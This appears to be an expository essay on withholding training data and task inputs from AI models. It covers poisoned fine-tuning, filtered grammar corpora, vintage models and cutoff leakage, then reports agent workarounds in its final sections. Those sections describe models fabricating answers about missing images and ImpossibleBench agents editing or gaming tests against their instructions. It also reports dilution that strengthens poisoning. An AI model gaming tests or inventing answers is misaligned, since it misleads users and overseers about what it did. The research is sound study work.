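Filters usually judge each example separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found cases where this gives the wrong result. They fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, each with a prompt that openly made passing the grading script the only goal. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. They then mixed in honest examples with an ordinary prompt, until the cheating examples made up 20 per cent of the data. Misaligned answers rose to 16 per cent when the prompt about passing the script was present, but did not change when it was absent.

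Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In a simplified form, suppose the model predicts how strongly a trait should appear from two clues, the kind of task and the special prompt:

strength of trait = a × (task present) + b × (prompt present).

In the cheating examples, both clues are always present and the trait has strength 1, so training only requires that a + b = 1. This can be met with a large a and a small b, in which case the trait depends mostly on the task and little of it appears on other tasks. The honest examples have the same task but neither the prompt nor the trait, so they force a towards 0. This leaves b close to 1, and the prompt then brings out the trait on any task where the prompt appears.

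The full paper, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), reports the same effect in data that no teacher model wrote, so the effect is not limited to subliminal learning. The training examples in that experiment were questions about the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. All of these experiments used small models and datasets built for the purpose, so it's unclear how often ordinary training data would produce the effect. But if the same example can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another, a filter that checks examples one at a time cannot always classify it correctly.

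Choosing what to leave out can create a trait by itself. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on lists of random numbers between 0 and 999, without a teacher model. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular animal as its favourite. They then trained a new copy on the same lists but masked some numbers from the loss. Masking numbers that pushed against elephants, for example, could make elephants the model's favourite.

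This result is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why it works, but it is a clear case of withheld data giving a model a new behaviour. The researchers chose the numbers to produce that behaviour, so it was not a reaction to the gap. The numbers that worked also varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different seeds, so a filter designed for another purpose is unlikely to have this effect.

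## Withholding a grammatical construction, a fact or an art style

The best evidence that a model can fill a gap in its training data comes from studies that remove something much smaller than medicine or virology. Researchers who remove a single grammatical construction can find nearly every example of it, then search the remaining text for whatever else the model might have learned it from.

### A beautiful five days

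"A beautiful five days" sounds right to English speakers, even though they normally say "five beautiful days" and don't put "a" before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a small language model could learn this construction without seeing it. They trained their models on BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a human learner. They found 2,448 cases of the construction, in about 0.02 per cent of the utterances, and removed them all.

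They then tested the models on 2,027 new phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. Each came with four faulty versions, along the lines of "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed only if it gave the correct phrase a higher score than all four, where

score = (1 / length) × log [P(phrase, given the words before it) / P(phrase, from word frequencies alone)].

Dividing by the second probability stops a phrase from winning merely because its words are common.

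Models trained on the full text passed about 70 per cent of the time, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent by treating the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. A better baseline is probably 20 per cent, because a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first that often. By either baseline, the filtered models kept more than half of the full-text models' above-chance score. Like people, they also gave poor ratings to phrases like "a blue five pencils", where the adjective is of the wrong kind.

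In another version of the experiment, the team rearranged each example into an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37 per cent on the ungrammatical order and about 43 per cent on the correct one, which was absent from their training data. Something in the rest of the text evidently supported the correct order.

To find out what helps models learn a construction they have never seen, such as "a beautiful five days", Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, repeating other text to keep the total the same. Phrases like "a few days" and "six months is a long time" also treat several things as a single unit. Removing the 62,744 examples of this kind made the unseen construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. It also became less likely when the team evened out how often adjectives and numbers follow "a" or "an". Removing phrases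 like "the beautiful five days", which look most similar, had almost no effect. Removing a large amount of random text did less harm than removing the related constructions that helped.

The search may have left some examples in the data, since it caught 17 of 18 cases in a hand-checked sample. To test whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald added 300 examples of a wrong word order, which was probably more than the number of correct examples they had missed. The scores hardly changed, so a few hundred missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47 per cent.

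### Fifteen other omissions

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, applied the same idea to 15 sets of constructions in English Wikipedia. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights", as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model could still learn subject-verb agreement from simpler subjects and from similar phrases elsewhere in a sentence. The team trained Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design, all with about 67 million parameters. They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

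| Test (per cent correct) | Transformer, unfiltered | Transformer, filtered | LSTM, unfiltered | LSTM, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the targeted tests | 73.4 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 66.7 |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 82.1 | 74.2 | 81.3 | 58.1 |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 92.4 | 63.1 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
| "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.9 |

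The average drop is small, but the Transformers lost most of their ability to tell that "ever" can follow "only", although they had still read plenty of sentences with "ever" in other settings. Where accuracy barely moved, the models often became less certain. For sentences like the one about Ann, the gap in log probability between the right and wrong versions fell from 8.3 to less than 5. The unfiltered Transformers scored only 37 per cent on questions like "Should I ever join?", so they had no ability on that test for filtering to remove. Some filters removed a construction only when it contained the words used in the test, so other examples of the rule stayed in the training data.

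Withholding a construction did not improve the models' grammar elsewhere. Averaged across all 67 tests and all filters, accuracy rose by 0.03 percentage points for the Transformers and fell by 0.39 for the LSTMs.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the sentences that make this kind of learning possible. Using the same tests and Transformer design, they estimated how much each training sentence influenced the model's preference for the grammatical version. For each construction, they took the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained the model without them. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five constructions common enough to allow the comparison, it also fell further than when they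 removed 60,000 direct examples.

The influential sentences resembled the missing construction more in structure than in vocabulary. For example, the models did better on the test sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" after training on "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which shares the link between a plural subject and "themselves" but little else. Typically, the influential sentences met a construction's structural conditions 4.7 times as often as random sentences did, but their words were only 15 to 33 per cent closer to those of the test sentences. Their effects were also fairly specific to one construction, since removing the sentences that supported it lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

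Dai and colleagues did not check by hand for direct examples that the filters had missed. The largest drops also tended to be in constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place. Dai and colleagues cite other studies, such as *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), in which models generalised to missing constructions only weakly or not at all.

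### How an English model learned French

GPT-2 learned its basic French from text that its developers had meant to exclude. They filtered non-English pages out of the training data, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reports that about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly as much text as fifteen or twenty novels. The developers tested translation by showing the model pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new English sentence to translate. Someone who knew only about the filter might have credited any success to inference from English.

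Such leakage is hard to avoid in a large corpus. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found that supposedly English training sets contain hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens, even when these make up less than 1 per cent of the text. Models performed better in a language when their training data accidentally included more of it. Leakage would produce this pattern, whereas an ability inferred from English should depend much less on the amount of text in that language. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) found that Google's PaLM model was also unintentionally trained on over 30 million translated sentence pairs, and concluded that such text partly explains how smaller models translate.

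### Painting styles from a model trained on photographs

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image generator on photographs and then tried to teach it the styles of individual artists. To remove art from a collection of captioned photographs, they filtered it first by words in the captions and then by how closely each image matched terms related to art, which left 9.1 million images. In hand-checked samples of 10,000, the share containing any kind of art fell from 3.15 to 0.71 per cent. Most of what remained was sculptures, logos and installations. The filtered sample contained no paintings, though the whole collection could still contain as many as 2,700. The part of the system that reads captions was trained on text alone, so it may have held information about art, but none linked to pictures.

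For each of 17 artists, the team then trained a small number of added parameters on 9 to 50 paintings. They compared the results with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public generator trained on 600 million images, almost a third of which contain art by the team's estimate. In the main comparisons, people looked at three works by an artist and chose which of two generated images matched the style better.

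- When Stable Diffusion had only the artist's name to go on, 76.2 per cent of choices favoured the model trained on photographs.
- When Stable Diffusion used StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training, only 31.5 per cent did.
- When both models had the same kind of added parameters and had to restyle an existing image, they did about equally well.

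The first comparison is unfair because only the photograph model had just been trained on the artist's paintings. The last is the fairest, and it suggests that earlier exposure to art adds little once a model has trained on a few examples. Without that training, a gap remained, with StyleAligned scoring 0.47 on an automatic measure of style when used with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph model. The two models were also trained on very different amounts of data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of withholding art.

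Ren and colleagues traced some of the new pictures to the training images that had contributed most. The top five were all paintings for a picture in the style of Picasso, but photographs for others in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, so the model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary scenes. It still had to be trained on the paintings, so it relearned the styles quickly rather than inferring them. The team points out that leaving an artist's work out of the training data may do little to protect a style that anyone can add later with a couple of dozen pictures.

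### Locating an unnamed city

The unnamed-city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each training example stated the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, such as 16,900 kilometres between City 50337 and Sydney.

That distance alone places the city on a huge circle around Sydney. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance identifies the right one. The model needed more than three examples because the researchers had added random errors of up to 200 kilometres. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the location. There were 5,045 examples for each coded city.

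GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned copies. It picked a typical local food from five options 57 per cent of the time, with the wrong options drawn from nearby countries. GPT-4 was much better at both kinds of question. Its typical error in predicting distances to faraway cities was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had learned the location during fine-tuning, because it did no better than an untrained model when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and did not let it reason in writing.

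The researchers gave the model only hints about each city, but they did tell it that each code stood for a real one. They chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 could mistake a less famous city for a better-known one. It mistook Ankara for Istanbul, even when given distances to nearby Turkish cities.

### Which gaps a model can fill

A model can fill a gap in its training data most easily when a simple rule connects the missing item to the remaining text. In another task from *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 was trained on the inputs and outputs of hidden arithmetic functions. It could write out most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complex formulas. When the examples came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions, it identified the pair more often than chance but still did poorly.

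Models sometimes learn things from their training data that they can't reliably report. The researchers trained models on single tosses of a coin that landed on one side with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.8. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models were often wrong when asked for the probability, but those trained on the 0.8 coin rated 0.8 as a more likely answer than those trained on the 0.7 coin did. From this difference alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

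GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that scale helps, although the two models may differ in more than size. Scale matters less when the training text contains many examples closely related to what was withheld, as the grammar studies showed with tiny models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to models that use facts from earlier training to explain data they are given later. It also cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show, even when no training example names it.

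*Connecting the Dots* judged the models of 2024 unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. Current models are far stronger, so the success rates it reports are probably out of date. But even a stronger model needs evidence to infer from. Constructions related to a withheld rule of grammar appear on almost every page, while the remaining text may contain no trace of the events of a whole missing era.

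## Withholding everything written after a chosen year

Some researchers have trained language models only on old text, which leaves out more than any filter for medicine or viruses. If a model's training data end in 1930, they contain nothing about nuclear weapons, antibiotics or digital computers. Historians hope that such "vintage" models will help them study how people once wrote and thought. The models are also useful for studying generalisation. If one correctly answers a question about a later subject, it must have inferred or guessed the answer, unless later text has slipped into its training data.

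### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and the same amount of compute on FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages.

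Levine and colleagues found that talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the models, though talkie still did worse on average.

The half that disappeared is easy to explain, since the model's training data don't cover events after the chosen year. The other half could come from the restriction or from the quality of the text. Someone has to scan old books and newspapers and turn the images into text with software, which makes many mistakes. In one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "everything" became "everytliinff".

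Levine and colleagues measured the damage from transcription errors by training models on the same old texts, transcribed either by conventional software or by people. With the same amount of compute, the models trained on the software's transcriptions achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training data is meant to exclude.

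The twins' training text therefore differs in quality and subject mix as well as date. Levine and colleagues suspect that the first two differences explain why talkie does worse on some tests. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff date. A fairer comparison would match the subjects and use either hand-transcribed old text or web text with similar errors added. Until someone makes that comparison, neither talkie's lower scores nor its equal scores in language and numeracy can show whether restriction harms a model.

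### The language of the tests

The tests themselves are in modern English, a further complication that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, going through the text about 2.6 times. They then tested it and several other models on HellaSwag, in which a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

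They removed the questions that depended on modern life, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite about 2,000 of the rest in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text from before 1900.

| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
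| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but rewriting the questions lowered the modern models' scores by 7 and 12 points and raised those of two vintage models by almost 4. Tests in modern English therefore understate what some vintage models have learned. But even on the rewritten questions, talkie scored slightly below Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters. On the original questions, it scored only about as well as GPT-2 XL, which has about an eighth as many parameters as talkie.

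### Reading the old or not reading the new

Vintage models have an advantage in predicting text from their own period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. They tested open-weight models by checking whether each model gave the real answer a higher probability than wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The table shows how often each model did so, as a percentage.

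| Model | Missing text | Passages for a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |

talkie beat its twin on all three kinds of question. The fine-tuned Qwen model helps to explain why. It had already read a great deal of modern text, but some further training on period text brought it close to talkie at filling in missing passages. On that task, most of talkie's advantage seems to come from having read old text, with little benefit from not having read anything newer. On the other two tasks, fine-tuning gave a smaller gain or none, so talkie's much larger amount of old text, or possibly the cutoff itself, may matter more there.

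Results in Polish show how strongly relevant training text can affect performance. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) compares models trained on pre-1918 Polish with modern Polish models by their loss in bits per byte, which is comparable across models that tokenize text differently. On old text that none of the pre-1918 models had trained on, the smallest of them, with 47 million parameters, had a loss of 1.333, compared with 1.573 for a modern model with 1.5 billion parameters.

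The ranking changed completely when Underwood and colleagues had models write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 on missing text and 96.1 on knowledge and inference, while talkie's chat version scored 6.3 and 22.6. GPT-6 Astra was also better at matching the style of a particular decade. Because GPT-6 Astra is a far stronger model, this comparison doesn't measure the effect of restriction either, but it does show that a model trained on later text can write well about the past. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their own answers, rather than from models trained without later text.

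### A programming problem for a model from 1930

Computer programming is the most direct test of whether talkie can adapt to an unknown subject. Levine and colleagues gave a series of vintage models and their modern counterparts short problems in Python, a language that appeared in 1991. Each prompt included some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was correct.

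This is a generous way to score a weak model. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being right, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

If p were only 1 per cent, the model would still solve the problem 63 per cent of the time. Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training data included code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

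One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f", and talkie had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding line and changed only the plus sign in "+ 5" to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that talkie understands inverse functions.

That may be right, but a model that makes 100 near-copies of a line could change the sign in one of them by luck. The result would be more convincing if the model solved many other such problems, or solved this one in most of its attempts. The idea of reversing a calculation was familiar long before 1931, and the prompt supplied nearly all the Python the model needed. talkie's success therefore resembles the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models could answer questions about withheld biology once the prompt contained the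 relevant abstract.

The twin already knew some programming, so its much higher score doesn't show which model adapts better. A fair test would teach both models an invented language from examples in the prompt. If restriction makes a model more adaptive, talkie should learn the language faster.

### Teaching talkie to program

Further training narrowed the gap considerably. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie and its twin in the same way on 100,000 records of agents working on software problems. Both then attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in software projects.

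talkie solved 4.48 per cent of the tasks on average over five test runs, or 20 tasks per run. The twin solved 5.75 per cent over three runs, or about 26 tasks. talkie's individual results ranged from 16 to 23, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. A model that had never read about computers thus relearned enough to come close to one that had.

However, both scores are very low, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The twin's earlier training might give it a clearer advantage on easier tasks or after less fine-tuning. talkie also did not overtake its twin, which might have happened if restricted training had made it learn better.

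### Text from after the cutoff

All these experiments depend on keeping out text written after the cutoff, but old archives contain a surprising amount of it. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern edition of an old work may have a new introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise documents containing anachronistic phrases and used it to filter talkie's training data, but it missed some of these documents.

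When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt. This could have been a good guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. But talkie also named New Deal laws from the 1930s, though it got some dates wrong, and had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Nobody could have inferred those names from text written before 1931.

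Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from TypewriterLM's training data, then tested several models for leakage in two ways. The first measured the models' loss on descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The vintage models' loss began to rise around their cutoff dates and stayed higher for later events. The loss of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat.

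Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise in loss for talkie, using nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times*. The rise was steepest for events in the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. If talkie could work out much of the later twentieth century from what came before, its loss should have risen less. But unfamiliar names and words also raise the loss, so a model might anticipate the general course of events and still predict the descriptions badly.

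A model can have a low loss on an event it has never read about, and the average loss can be high even if a few events have leaked. In their second test, Luo and colleagues therefore asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and say when they happened. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the answers. A strict pass required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, while a relaxed pass did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of events that passed.

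| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, fine-tuned | 1913 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, fine-tuned | 1900 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

These rates are very low. Even by the relaxed standard, talkie recalled only about nine events from after its cutoff. But the test can easily miss leakage in a weak model. TypewriterLM passed the strict test on only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff, though most of them were presumably in its training data. That data could also have covered many later events that the model failed to recall. talkie recalled far more earlier events, so its near-total failure on later ones is better evidence that the leakage was limited. Even so, the strict test missed some leakage in talkie, which scored zero on later events but clearly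 had some knowledge of the New Deal.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the library had dated by their first volume. A journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass the filter with all its later volumes, even those from the 1960s.

Fine-tuning can also bring in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues drew talkie's first question-and-answer examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but later stages used Claude models to judge its answers and hold conversations with it. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues required every answer in the fine-tuning data to use only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This method was stricter, but modern models still helped write questions and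 select examples.

### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a vintage model trained only on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that a model can work out important missing knowledge by reasoning from the text it was given.

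Researchers can't run this test by telling a modern model to forget Einstein, or by hiding the names. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a related experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. For three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, the model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent with the names replaced, which is about the same as guessing.

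The exception was special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. The model chose correctly every time, even with the names replaced, because it could still recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2). It was relying on memory, which is why Hassabis's test needs a model that has never read the theory.

The online post *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) describes an early attempt at this kind of test by Michael Hla, who trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, and similar models with later cutoffs.

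The training data for these models differed in amount and type as well as date, and those differences could explain any gap in ability as much as withholding fewer years could. GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, while the model described in *GPT-1905*, a page Hla published under the name mhla, was trained on about 40 billion. The model with the latest cutoff was trained only on text from 1900 to 1964, and its page, *GPT-1964*, describes it as "mostly useless" because of overtraining on newspapers.

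To teach GPT-1900 to reason about physics, Hla trained it further on physics texts and then used reinforcement learning. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the task for one version. The model receives experimental evidence that nineteenth-century physics can't explain and must work out what is wrong with the old theory. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy.

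This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. But such scores don't show that a model worked out the physics from the evidence alone. Luo and colleagues note that GPT-1900's fine-tuning used answers freely written by modern language models, which may have introduced modern ideas.

According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model's training data also included some text from after 1900, which is why Hla trained a stricter version. GPT-1900 is also a weak model. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it scored 23.9 per cent on the harder ARC school science questions, where guessing typically gives about 25 per cent. A model at that level seems very unlikely to be able to work out twentieth-century physics by reasoning.

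A serious attempt at Hassabis's test would need a much stronger model and a much cleaner cutoff. A single leaked paper could spoil it. For instance, the report of the 1919 eclipse observations that supported general relativity appeared in a journal founded in 1665, so a filter that dated articles by their journal's first volume would let it through. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model might lack the reasoning ability even if the clues were in the text. An alternative that avoids leaks from old journals, suggested in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), is to give AI systems artificial worlds with invented, hidden laws and test whether they can find simple theories to explain them.

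Larger vintage models may come, though probably not large enough to match modern ones. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. In June the project's model list, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, included only 13-billion-parameter versions, and in September Yakura and colleagues still described talkie at that size as one of the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but Olmo 3 used several times that amount in pretraining alone.

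## Withholding information from AI agents while they work

Developers can also withhold information from a trained model while it works. The concern that restriction will backfire is more plausible here than it is for training data. Pretraining gives a model no reason to look for missing text, but an agent has a task to finish and tools to use, so it may find another way to finish when the obvious one is blocked.

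Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a report, but the file is missing. The agent can say so, make up a summary from the report's title, or look for another copy, perhaps in an old email. Looking for another copy is a workaround, and the user would probably welcome it. A workaround becomes a problem when someone withheld the file on purpose, or when it defeats the point of the task, as when a student finds the answers to an exam. A workaround need not involve any new ability, since even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the relevant abstracts once they had them.

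### Questions about missing images

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of whether a model admits that something is missing. The company took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and removed all the charts. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5, its older reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5.

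OpenAI thinks models can learn this behaviour in reinforcement learning, where a confident answer that satisfies the grader earns a high reward. Kalai and colleagues made a similar argument about tests that give no credit for "I don't know". To counter the behaviour, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Some tasks lacked an essential input such as an image, some had broken tools, and some were programming jobs with an obstacle that the model could not remove.

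GPT-5 differs from o3 in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole improvement. The improvement also seems to have carried over only partly to other situations. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable questions, GPT-5 declined to answer 53 per cent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44 per cent for o3.

The improvement didn't last, either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports results for two newer versions. The table combines results from both documents and shows the percentage of each model's answers that were deceptive.

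| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing images, flexible answer format | – | – | 34 | 54 |
| Missing images, strict answer format | – | – | 34 | 89 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Impossible programming tasks | 47 | 17 | 18 | 26 |

The later document splits the image test in two and counts any attempt at an answer, so its figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. But the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is large. OpenAI traces part of it to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 tended to obey even though they didn't let it say that the image was missing. Made-up answers also became more common when the format was flexible, so these instructions can't be the whole explanation.

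Some of GPT-5.2's failures on programming tasks were closer to workarounds. When the code the model received did not match the task, it tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI did not intend this but considers it arguably benign, since the model really attempted the task.

Over the same period, the share of deceptive answers in ordinary use fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent. A model can therefore become more honest in general while getting worse at handling one kind of missing information.

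### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured workarounds more directly by giving agents programming tasks that they could not pass honestly. Normally, an agent receives written instructions and automatic tests that check its code. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Correct code fails this test, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The share of tasks an agent passes is therefore its cheating rate.

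The team made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that demands a different result for the same input. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write the changes for 349 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the known correct fix could still pass.

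In the main experiment, the agents could read and edit the tests, although they were instructed not to change them. They could submit several times and learned which tests had failed. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and o3 49 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks.

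More capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhong and colleagues also found that the easier the original task was, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that in a complicated project, even a shortcut requires the agent to understand a lot of code.

### Hiding the tests

The researchers then restricted access to the SWE-bench tests. When they hid the tests completely, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. Most of the few solutions that still passed seemed to be written broadly enough to handle unexpected tests. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating, probably because tests often settle details that written instructions leave open.

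Letting the agents read the tests but not change them restored performance on the honest tasks and stopped the agents from cheating by editing the tests. This compromise worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing. It worked less well for models such as GPT-5 and o3, which also wrote code that passed a faulty test without following the instructions.

Withholding access thus lowered the rate of successful workarounds, and withholding more lowered it further. This is because an agent that can't see a test has little to tailor its code to. However, the experiment counted only successful workarounds, and some agents may have tried to cheat on the hidden tests and failed. The result is therefore better evidence that agents had fewer opportunities to cheat than that they were less inclined to.

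Feedback about failed tests had a similar effect, helping agents both to solve tasks as intended and to cheat. Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on honest tasks from 80 to 83 per cent and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

### Clearer instructions and permission to stop

Hiding the tests has a drawback, but stricter instructions reduced cheating without significantly lowering performance on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time with the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. With the strictest, which told it to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, the rate fell to 1 per cent. The rate for o3 fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

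The loosest prompt orders the agent to pass all the tests, which it can't do honestly, so some of this "cheating" could be an attempt to comply. That isn't the main explanation, because both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the order was dropped. Explicit instructions to stop seem to have mattered more, though they helped less in larger projects. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 66 per cent of the time with a loose prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55 to 50 per cent.

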